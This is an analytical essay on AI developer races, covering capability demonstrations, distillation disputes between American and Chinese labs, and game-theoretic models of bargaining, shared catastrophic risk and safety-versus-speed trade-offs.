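Researchers spend much of their effort on ideas that fail. Once a company demonstrates a new ability, its competitors know it is achievable and can commit people and computing power to it with less risk. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. OpenAI reported that o1 did better when it had longer to think, but hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* describes R1 and DeepSeek's V3 model as rivalling OpenAI's models with much less money and computing power.

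OpenAI's announcement could have shown DeepSeek that longer reasoning was worth pursuing. The timing doesn't prove that it did, because four months is short for such a project and DeepSeek may have started before the announcement. DeepSeek then gave away more than OpenAI had, by publishing R1's files and describing how it trained the model.

Competitors can also learn from a model's answers. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is useful for training a reasoning model. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly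 half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Finally, a successful demonstration can help rivals raise money, as Sputnik helped American scientists. In June 2023, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the French start-up Mistral raised €105 million although it was weeks old and had no product. That September Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. ChatGPT was probably not the only reason for either investment, but it had made the market for such products obvious. A display could also make it harder for rivals to raise money, if investors decided that nobody could catch the leader.

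Some displays give away more than others, and the most convincing ones may help rivals most. A score from an independent tester reveals little except that something is possible. A mathematical proof also reveals one finished piece of work. A model on public sale will answer millions of questions from anyone, including competitors, so it is the display they can test most thoroughly.

### What is established about copying

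Some Chinese organisations have written that they train AI on the outputs of American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that the methods are becoming more sophisticated. An earlier review of more than 80 papers and patents, covered in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found the same practice among military researchers.

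The evidence against particular companies comes mainly from their accusers. CyberScoop reported that in September 2026 three American security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, and described distillation as the core of their development strategy. Later that month OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). China's commerce ministry called the agencies' allegations groundless, but it also defended distillation as a common practice that American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Some prominent American developers do borrow from China in another way, by building products on Chinese open models (Hsiao, 2026, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*).

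Nobody has shown how much copying has helped China's AI sector. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the accusers have not measured this. Anthropic attributed only about 1% of the 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek and did not date them, so they are weak evidence about R1. DeepSeek has denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Anthropic has a stake in the argument, since it supports American limits on chip exports and blames distillation for making those limits look ineffective.

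Distilled models may also be weaker than they look. White House official Michael Kratsios wrote that they "appear to match" American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If copying a rival's answers improved a model's scores more than its ability, those scores would be a bluff.

### Strength that changes during the contest

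Animals tire and suffer injuries during a contest, but they cannot grow larger. A developer that loses a comparison can rent or buy more computing capacity if it has capital and access to chips, an option that the animal models leave out. Anthropic, for example, has announced that a deal with SpaceX, which also develops AI, will substantially increase Anthropic's capacity in the near term. American export controls make this harder for Chinese developers by restricting what they can buy.

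Assessment is also less reliable when strength changes. Averaging past observations works in the sequential assessment game because the difference in strength stays the same. In the earlier example, an animal that was weaker by 0.5 had a 2% chance of thinking itself the stronger after 16 exchanges. If the difference instead drifts at random between exchanges, with a standard deviation of 0.25, old observations gradually become useless. Even with the best possible weighting, the animal's standard error never falls below about 0.47. An animal that was currently weaker by 0.5 would think itself the stronger about 14% of the time, however long the contest had lasted.

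A display also comes too late to prevent the work behind it, so developers who must keep building stronger models to prove their strength are already racing. A stag can roar at many rivals without growing any further, but a developer has to train a better model before it can publish a better score, and it can then use that model to write code and do research.

A company could show its strength with audited accounts or computing contracts instead of a new model, but it would still have to acquire the money or the computers first.

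### Models kept inside companies

Outsiders know little about the models that developers have not released. OpenAI's October proofs are some of the best public evidence, but they do not show how much the company was using the model behind them to develop its next one. That would matter more in a race towards recursive self-improvement, and a developer could make a lot of this kind of progress without making anything public.

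Companies sometimes learn about a rival's unreleased work indirectly. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's traffic before MiniMax released the model it was training, and checked the timing against MiniMax's published plans. Companies might also steal a rival's work. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games in which people played companies and governments racing to build advanced AI. Players very often stole model files or secret methods, but this is only suggestive because people may take more risks in a game than in office.

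A developer that keeps a model private prevents competitors from distilling it and gives them less time to respond. But it also gives up revenue that could pay for more computing power, so commercial developers are unlikely to hide everything.

Governments face a similar choice about secret weapons. *Conceal or Reveal?*, a study of anti-submarine warfare in the Cold War, notes that a rival must know about a capability to be impressed by it, but may then find a way to counter it. The choice depends on how unique the capability is and how the rival is likely to respond. By this reasoning, a developer should be more willing to show a result that competitors cannot use than a method they could copy within weeks.

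Governments may even reveal a capability in order to make a rival spend money rather than show restraint. War on the Rocks, a publication on military affairs, gives the example of American investment in bombers, which exploited the Soviet military's emphasis on air defence.

### Why rivals misrepresent their strength

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why governments fight when they could settle and avoid the costs of war. Suppose two states dispute $100, and a war would cost each $20 and give each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Each therefore expects $30 from fighting, so both would be better off with any split that gives each more than $30.

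If both states are certain of victory, however, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 can give both that much. In general, no agreement is possible when their estimated chances of winning add up to more than 100% plus the combined cost of war as a share of the prize. Here the limit is 140%, so estimates of 95% and 50% would rule out an agreement.

Rational governments should be able to correct such a disagreement by sharing what they know, but Fearon argues that they don't because each also wants a good settlement. If claiming to be strong would get a state a better offer, it would do so whether or not the claim was true, so its rival has no reason to believe it. The state can make the claim more credible by building weapons or mobilising troops, but these steps can also increase the risk of war.

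A state may also hide real strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own untested army. Russia might have compromised if it had known what Japan knew, but explaining how it planned to win would have reduced Japan's chances.

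Concealment misled the United States in Korea in 1950. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* describes how American officials looked for signs that China would intervene as they considered sending troops into the North. They saw no obvious military preparations and concluded that the risk was negligible, but China intervened within weeks.

In these cases the secrets already exist, but Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) show in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* why states create them. In their models, two states begin with no private information, invest in military capacity and then bargain. Each has reason to keep the other uncertain about how much it has built, even though this creates a risk of war.

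Suppose a state was certain to build a particular number of weapons. Its rival would offer just enough to avoid a war with a state of that strength. The state could then secretly build fewer weapons, save the money and receive the same offer. But a rival that expected this would offer less, giving the state a reason to build more again. A predictable choice is therefore unstable, much as a fixed time limit is in the war of attrition. A state that seems weak may have a further reason for secrecy. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites work by Andrew Kydd in which such states tend to arm in private so that they can bargain for more.

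This theory applies best to AI developers that could share the prize, for example by dividing a market. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that bargaining poorly describes a race for a technology that would suddenly give the winner far more power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to states competing over AI, but considers private information less dangerous than the difficulty of making binding agreements. Two developers that knew each other's strength exactly could still race if neither trusted the other to keep an agreement.

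### Openness and security

Openness about military investment can prevent wars. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) presents a model in which peace prevails when investment is perfectly visible, because the threat of attack deters a state from arming. If a state can arm unseen, its rival may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

Inspections could provide this openness, but inspectors may learn more than a state wants to reveal. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a deal in which one state promises not to arm and another watches for cheating. Let λ be the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, k its cost, and G what the state gains if it succeeds. Let τ be the chance of detecting a programme that has not yet succeeded, and S what the two states together save by keeping to the deal. If later payoffs count almost as much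 as present ones, the state will comply when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

The right side is what the state can expect to gain by cheating. The left side is the most it can expect to lose, because the deal ends if the other state catches it or if the programme succeeds. Suppose a programme costs 1, has a 10% chance of success and would bring a gain of 60. If the two states save 20 by keeping to the deal, the chance of detection has to be at least 17% to deter cheating, and if they save only 10, it has to be at least 44%.

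Inspections make cheating easier to detect, but they may also reveal the inspected state's weaknesses. The inspecting state might then do better by breaking the deal and exploiting what it has learned. If enough inspection to deter cheating would also reveal too much, no deal is possible.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Together these arms races account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, and outsiders could not be sure it had ended its weapons programmes. Between the wars, Britain feared that inspectors would discover its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count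 without inspections.

AI developers have a similar problem when they want to prove their strength. A company could let a rival examine its models, computers and research plans, but the rival might copy its methods. Independent testers can reduce this risk by publishing only a score and keeping everything else secret.

### Disclosure on condition that the rival discloses

In some circumstances, rivals that can prove their strength will reveal it voluntarily. The strongest have reason to disclose, so their rivals take silence as a sign of weakness. The next strongest then have reason to disclose too, and so on until nearly everyone has. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example where this fails and proposes a remedy.

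In their example, one country offers another a share of a disputed territory without knowing how strong the other is. The second country has a weak point in one of two places. Suppose the first country would gain 10 by attacking the right place and lose 15 by attacking the wrong one. If it has to guess, it loses 2.5 on average, so it does not attack. An inspection would reveal the second country's strength but also the location of its weak point, so the second country refuses. If the first country thinks the second is unlikely to be strong, it offers too little, and the second goes to war if it is strong.

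The remedy is for each side to commit in advance to a rule under which it discloses its information and carries out an agreed settlement only if the other side's rule commits it to do the same. Otherwise it keeps its information secret and punishes the other side. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such rules can support any feasible outcome in which each side expects to do at least as well as it could while being punished. This includes outcomes that can't be improved for one side without making the other worse off. In the example, the second country could safely reveal its weak point because the first would have committed not to attack it.

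They also show how computer programs that read each other's code could do this. If each program waited to see whether the other would cooperate, neither would ever finish, so each cooperates unconditionally on rare occasions. If the chance of this is 1% at each step, a cheat can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

The conditions are demanding. Each side must be able to prove that its information is true and that it will follow the rule it has shown. The sides must also agree on a settlement, and punishment must leave a cheat no better off than if it had cooperated. Sharing code can also expose the secrets the rule was meant to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI systems could place copies of themselves in a sealed environment, where the copies would inspect each other and report only what each side had committed to do. They accept that neither today's institutions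 nor today's AI systems can make such commitments.

AI companies could imitate part of the scheme by giving their results to a trusted tester, which would publish a ranking only if all of them took part. No company would then have to reveal its strength first. But to prevent a race, the companies would also have to bind themselves to act on the ranking, so that the second-place company could not buy more computing power and keep racing.

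## Shared disaster and the payoff for backing down

A stag that leaves a fight escapes injury. A company that leaves the AI race can save the money it would have spent, but a catastrophe caused by a rival's model could still harm it. This shared risk means the weaker party gains much less by backing down.

### When the injury reaches everyone

In Maynard Smith and Parker's model of unequal rivals, the weaker animal retreats when D/V is greater than (1 − x)/x, where x is the stronger animal's chance of winning. As an illustration, the condition below adapts that model to a shared disaster of this kind, but it does not come from their paper.

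Let D be each developer's loss from a disaster, q2 the probability of disaster if both race, and q1 the probability if only the stronger one does. By racing, the weaker developer expects (1 − x)V − q2D. By retreating, it gives up the prize and still expects to lose q1D. It therefore does better to retreat only if

(q2 − q1)D > (1 − x)V.

Suppose the stronger developer has a 70% chance of winning, and the risk of disaster is 20% if both race and 15% if only the stronger one does. The weaker developer should then retreat only if D is more than six times V. An animal with the same 30% chance of winning should retreat once D is more than about 0.43 times V. The thresholds differ because the animal avoids a 70% risk of injury by leaving, while the developer reduces the risk of disaster by only five percentage points.

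| Risk if both race | Risk if only the stronger races | Weaker retreats if D/V is above |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 1.5 |
| 20% | 10% | 3 |
| 20% | 15% | 6 |
| 20% | 19% | 30 |
| 20% | 20% | Never retreats |

In the last row, the size of the disaster makes no difference because the weaker developer faces the same risk whatever it does. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds the same effect in a model of two players deciding when to deploy a dangerous technology. Both bear the loss whoever deploys first, so it doesn't affect their decision. Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". This region grows as the potential disaster gets worse, because the expected payoff from deploying falls while the incentive to be first stays the same. The result assumes that second place is worth almost nothing and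 that the rival is already racing.

The adapted condition assumes that both developers agree on the values and probabilities and choose only once. It also counts the prize even when a disaster follows. If a disaster destroyed the prize as well, the threshold in the example would fall from 6 to 4.8. The condition also leaves out which developer is more careful. A company that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's might believe that staying in the race makes a disaster less likely, in which case no disaster would be bad enough to make it leave.

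The condition also depends on the stronger developer choosing to race. In the example, a leader racing alone expects V − 0.15D, which is a loss once D exceeds about 6.7 times V. A disaster bad enough to make the weaker developer back down would therefore be almost bad enough to stop the leader too.

### Losses that fall on one company

Bankruptcy and wasted investment are private injuries, and a company can avoid them by leaving, as an animal can. If L is what a developer loses by racing and failing, the weaker one should retreat when

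xL + (q2 − q1)D > (1 − x)V.

In the example, a dollar of private loss affects the decision 14 times as much as a dollar of shared loss. If a failed race would cost the weaker developer a private loss of 30% of the prize's value, it should retreat once D reaches 1.8V instead of 6V.

Only losses that a company can still avoid count towards L. Anthropic and OpenAI have computing commitments worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Of these commitments, only the parts they could cancel give them a reason to stop.

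*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper on technology races between states, describes a "Limited Race" that ends when one state falls so far behind that its own research costs exceed what it can expect to gain, and it stops for good. This happens only if ordinary discoveries along the way are worth little. If they are valuable enough, the laggard continues even when it has almost no chance of winning. AI companies can sell models that fall well short of the final prize, so those far behind may also keep racing.

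A government could turn part of a shared loss into a private one by making developers liable for the harm they cause. Tan calculates that the suicide region disappears if this liability reaches 2D, the combined loss of the two players. No court could collect after human extinction, but Tan argues that liability would still deter developers, because they cannot know in advance whether a failure would be total. However, a company cannot pay more than it owns, so raising its liability above that amount would not deter it further.

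### The size of the prize

If the prize doubles, the disaster must be twice as bad to make the weaker developer retreat. But a developer can't lose more than everything it has. If it retreats only when the loss would be at least six times the prize, it would race for any prize worth more than a sixth of its whole future, even if a disaster would destroy that future. Male fig wasps similarly risk death to win a mate.

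A belief that the winner takes nearly everything makes this worse by raising V and lowering D. D falls because a company that expects to be worthless in second place has little left for a disaster to destroy. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, when the market is larger than a critical size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

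Some influential people say the winner of the AI race would gain almost everything. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". That year Amodei called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", as Katzke and Futerman note in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives examples from the American government. A commission that advises Congress on China recommended a project like the wartime Manhattan Project to build AGI, and the White House called winning the race "imperative" in its AI plan of July 2025.

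The forecast economic gains are also very large. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites estimates of up to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year worldwide. V would be much smaller, because customers and competitors would share the benefits.

There are good reasons to doubt that the winner would dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a small lead might not be enough and that a rival could close a larger one by stealing the leader's model or sabotaging its data centres. Very rapid progress might produce a bigger lead but would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems.

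Katzke and Futerman accept the assumption that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and argue that this makes racing more dangerous. If a country believed that its rival's superintelligence would leave it defenseless, it would have reason to attack before the rival finished building it. So even a mistaken belief in a decisive advantage could increase both the incentive to race and the risk of disaster.

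### When restraint is stable

Abraham and colleagues at the research organisation RAND model two countries that choose once, at the same time, between a normal pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. Exactly one country will build AGI first, and each has an even chance if both choose the same pace. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to y, which is below a half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents risks such as misuse, loss of control and war.

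Against a cautious rival, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − y)V on average and loses c. If

(0.5 − y)V > c,

it should accelerate whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger than the gain, two cautious countries have no reason to change. Suppose y is 0.3 and the prize is worth 100. Mutual caution is then stable if c is above 20.

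Mutual acceleration, however, is stable at any value of c. Once one country accelerates, both bear the full cost, and the other adds nothing to it by accelerating too. In the terms above, q2 equals q1. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second accelerating country increased the risk.

They also consider a version with repeated rounds, in which countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress until AGI arrives. Suppose a country would gain 20 by accelerating alone, and c is 11. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, caution is stable as long as it earns over 1 more per round in ordinary returns than accelerating does. If the chance is 50%, caution has to earn over 9 more. Countries therefore find it harder to hold back when they think AGI is close.

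Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful result. Their model has a leading state and a laggard, and each can race towards superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1. If the winner has raced, there is a 15% chance of disaster, but if it has paused there is none. Suppose that losing is worth nothing, that the leader has a 70% chance when both do the same, and that uncertainty about the technology is low (σ = 0.1 in their model). Their formulas then give these results:

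| Loss from disaster, relative to a safe win | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 2.6 | Both race |
| 2.6 to 4.9 | Both race, or both pause |
| Above 4.9 | Both pause |

If the leader pauses, the laggard could raise its chance of winning from 30% to 66% by racing, but racing would create a 10% risk of disaster. The laggard should pause too if the loss from a disaster would be above 2.6. If the leader races, the laggard can reduce the risk only from 15% to about 13.7% by pausing, so it should pause only if the loss would be above 12.8. The leader has more influence over the risk. If the loss would be above 4.9, the leader should pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard should then pause too.

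Restraint is easier when the winner takes less. If the loser still gets 30% of the value of a safe win, mutual pausing becomes stable at 1.5 instead of 2.6.

The two models differ on whether a terrible enough disaster would stop a race already under way. In the RAND model it would not, because one country cannot reduce the risk by slowing down alone. In the moratorium model either state can reduce the risk alone, because only the winner's safety matters.

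The second model also makes pausing unusually attractive. A state that pauses removes all danger from its own system and can still win the race, unlike an animal that leaves the prize to its rival. The 15% estimate comes from expert surveys, which Roussel and colleagues warn are highly uncertain.

They argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, and cite open letters, opinion polls and new AI safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't show that any government thinks a disaster would be several times as bad as victory would be good. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

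Further support has come since the paper appeared in May. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower frontier development, and other heads of American AI companies soon backed the idea, according to Fudenberg and Koh in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). This does not mean any of them would stop alone. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster prefer to stop if and only if their rivals do.

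### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against a country's own interests even if it would probably win. They start with a prisoner's dilemma and revise the payoffs in three steps. The payoff numbers only rank the outcomes for one country.

| Outcome | Case for racing | After adding risks | After doubting dominance | After adding cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
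| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first revision reflects dangers that technical safety work alone would not remove, such as a preventive war or the misuse of a system that obeys its owner. Racing also makes safety research less useful, because finding that a model is dangerous helps little if competition keeps its developer from stopping. The second revision reflects doubts that the winner would dominate. The third adds the benefits of cooperation, such as shared safety research and a lower risk of war.

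In the final version, a country should hold back if its rival does. If its rival races, however, it still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a country that races makes its rival more likely to do so. They wrote in 2025 that no real race to AGI had begun, partly because governments were investing relatively little. Their argument is less persuasive for companies already competing at the frontier.

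They recommend international agreements with inspections and penalties to keep rivals from racing. They are less sure about deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. Deterrence might buy time for safety work. But if AI companies became able to resist cyberattacks, states might have to threaten missile strikes instead, which would risk nuclear escalation.

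### What could make retreat pay

A leader could try to pay its rival to stop. In the earlier example, the weaker developer had a 30% chance of winning. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a disaster would cost each side 300. By racing, the weaker developer gains 30 in expected prize money and loses 15 through the added risk, so it should accept any payment above 15 to stop. The leader would then gain 30 from a more certain win and 15 from the lower risk, for a total of 45. A payment of 30, for example, would benefit both.

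The problem is that either side may break the deal. Stafford and Trager note that a laggard could take a single large payment and then continue to race. If the leader makes regular payments instead, it moves further ahead while the laggard is idle, until it no longer needs to pay. A laggard that can foresee this will start racing again before that point, so the leader will stop paying even earlier, and the deal may collapse before it begins.

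Tan suggests making the winner share the prize, for example through a "windfall clause" that commits it to giving away part of any extraordinary profits. If the winner had to give the loser a quarter of the prize, the difference between winning and losing would halve. In the adapted model, a disaster half as bad would then be enough to make the weaker developer back down. But somebody would have to enforce the clause against a company that might by then be extremely powerful.

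Stafford and Trager propose a pact that needs no outside enforcement. The laggard stops its own research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader withholds only the last discovery, which produces transformative AI and, in the model, ends the race. If either side breaks the pact, both return to racing permanently.

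The leader is then certain to finish first, and the laggard keeps gaining knowledge without doing its own research. Both face fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting, although its work remains dangerous. The laggard also stays close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing its knowledge.

Whether the pact holds depends on the gap between the leader and the laggard. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a race is avoidable whenever the laggard is far enough behind, and the laggard may drop out even without a pact. If they are worth more and the stakes of the final prize are high, avoiding a race may require a gap that is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, the pact holds only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind, because a laggard one discovery behind prefers to try to overtake, and a leader three or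 more ahead feels safe enough to stop sharing.

Unlike in the simpler models, higher stakes can help here. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing in this example from 4 to 1, the pact fails however large or small the gap between leader and laggard. The laggard would now give up the final prize, but the leader has too little to fear from a race to share anything.

The pact does not always require each side to see what the other is doing. A laggard that could research in secret might still comply if transformative AI was a long way off or accidents were likely and very harmful. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can instead share a discovery at fixed intervals. *The IAEA Solution* takes its name from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology under a treaty in which they give up nuclear weapons.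 About 40 countries could build such weapons and nine have, but critics worry that civilian help has also spread weapons technology.

A "discovery" in the model has no agreed equivalent in months or benchmark points, so it is hard to say which AI developers, if any, are the right distance apart. The leading American companies may be too close, since each has a realistic chance of overtaking the others. A Chinese developer further behind might have more reason to accept, but it would gain less by promising to stop if it can already learn from American models through distillation.

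## Whether knowing a rival's strength makes a race safer

If no payment or pact persuades the weaker developer to stop, both keep racing, and each has to decide how careful to be. That may depend on what each knows about the other's strength. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that this knowledge can make a disaster more likely. They called it an "information hazard", meaning true information that does harm when it spreads.

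### Trading safety for speed

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone.

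A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that rival. A team with no enmity does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Enmity is the highest risk of disaster that a team would accept to win if the alternative were victory by a perfectly safe rival.

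Suppose each team knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by reducing its own safety below s − Δ. It would then expect slightly less than s − Δ. By letting the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. It therefore has no reason to overtake if

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader takes as much care as it can without giving the second team a reason to overtake. Its safety is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader's safety rises to 1 and the risk falls to zero.

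These percentages are useful for comparing conditions but are not forecasts, because the model assumes that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster.

### Three states of knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues compare this race with one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and one in which each team knows only its own. The table applies their formulas to two teams.

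| What each team knows | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Risk if e = 1 and μ = 2 | Risk if e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | μ/(2e) | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | Its capability/(1 + e) | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | Its lead/e | 42% | 67% |

Teams that know nothing are the safest in both cases. Each has an even chance of winning, so each has a lot to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Developers today have far more evidence of their own progress and cannot go back to knowing nothing, so the practical choice is between the other two conditions.

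When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take more risks because they will probably lose anyway. The stronger team still wins, so the winner is careless only if both teams are weak. When teams know everyone's capability, the winner is careless whenever the two are close in capability, even if both are strong. The next table shows the difference for particular pairs of teams, with e = 1 and μ = 2. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses human players to test behaviour related to the weak teams' risk-taking.

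| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if each knows both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.4 | 25% | 90% |
| 1.5 and 0.3 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 90% | 90% |

As the range of capability, μ, grows, pairs of weak teams become rare faster than pairs of closely matched teams. If μ doubles from 2 to 4, the risk falls from 33% to 8% when teams know only their own capability, but only from 42% to 23% when they know everyone's. By the paper's formulas, full information is more dangerous than knowing only one's own capability when μ is above about 2.2 for an enmity of 0.25, 1.7 for an enmity of 0.5, and 1.4 for an enmity of 0.9, and safer below those values. The abstract states that information increases the danger and leaves out this exception, which the paper itself describes.

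These are averages over all possible pairs of teams. Two teams with similar capabilities can face more risk with full information, even where full information is safer on average. When enmity and μ are both 0.5, teams with capabilities of 0.4 and 0.35 face a 73% risk if each knows only its own capability and a 90% risk if each knows both.

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. With an enmity of 1 and a range of 2, adding a third team raises the risk from 0% to 33% when teams know no one's capability, from 33% to 50% when they know only their own, and from 42% to 53% when they know everyone's.

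### Adding luck

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to a race between two states. If one state's score is ahead by d, its chance of winning is

1/(1 + exp(−md)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6, and 88% when m is 20. As m rises without limit, the model turns back into the original one.

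A state gains little by cutting safety if luck will probably decide the race, so risk is usually lower when decisiveness is low. Openness then leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart in strength, but to cut safety in order to win if they discover they are close.

Emery-Xu and colleagues plot one case, with an enmity of 0.9 and a capability range of 1.44, in which letting states know each other's capabilities, rather than only their own, makes the race safer if decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous if it is above. As decisiveness falls and luck matters more, two close rivals that know each other's capabilities quickly become more careful, because a small sacrifice of safety no longer decides the outcome. A weak state that doesn't know its rival's capability adjusts more slowly, because it never learns that it is too far behind to have a real chance of winning.

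A decisiveness of 6 is high. At that level, a state that dropped every precaution would beat an equally capable and completely safe rival 99.8% of the time, compared with 73% at a decisiveness of 1. But 6 is not a general threshold. With these values of enmity and capability range, the 2013 formulas give the same risk, about 49%, in both conditions. The plotted case is therefore finely balanced, and the difference between the conditions must shrink again as decisiveness becomes extremely high.

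For two equally capable rivals that know they are equal, the model leads to a simple formula, which the paper does not give:

safety = 2/(decisiveness × enmity), up to a maximum of 1.

| Decisiveness | Risk if enmity is 0.2 | If 0.5 | If 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 0% | 33% | 63% |
| 20 | 50% | 80% | 89% |

Closeness alone therefore doesn't make a race dangerous. Equal rivals remain completely safe as long as decisiveness times enmity is at most 2.

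Both models start by assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster. But AI companies that are behind also train and release powerful models, and Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a version in which the loser's precautions matter too. Each side then takes less care, because part of the benefit of its caution goes to its rival. With the same enmity and capability range as in the plotted case, the risk is 20% if only the winner's precautions matter and 56% if both sides' matter equally. Both figures assume that luck plays no part and that neither state knows either side's capability.

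### Missiles, satellites and a hidden bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases, one for each combination of information and distance.

| | Rivals close together | Rivals far apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities hidden** | South Africa's nuclear weapons: low risk | The missile gap: high risk |
| **Capabilities known** | The space race: high risk | The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

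The "missile gap" was an imagined Soviet lead in long-range missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of them as early as 1959. The United States hurried to build its own, and by the time it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Khrushchev had meant his bluff to discourage the United States, but it spurred the country on. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible information about Soviet strength might have prevented the race.

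The dates only partly fit this explanation. The American arsenal grew from 40 missiles to more than 1,000 by 1965, after the United States had learned that it was ahead. By then the two countries were also competing over how many missiles they had, whereas the model describes a race to be first with a new technology.

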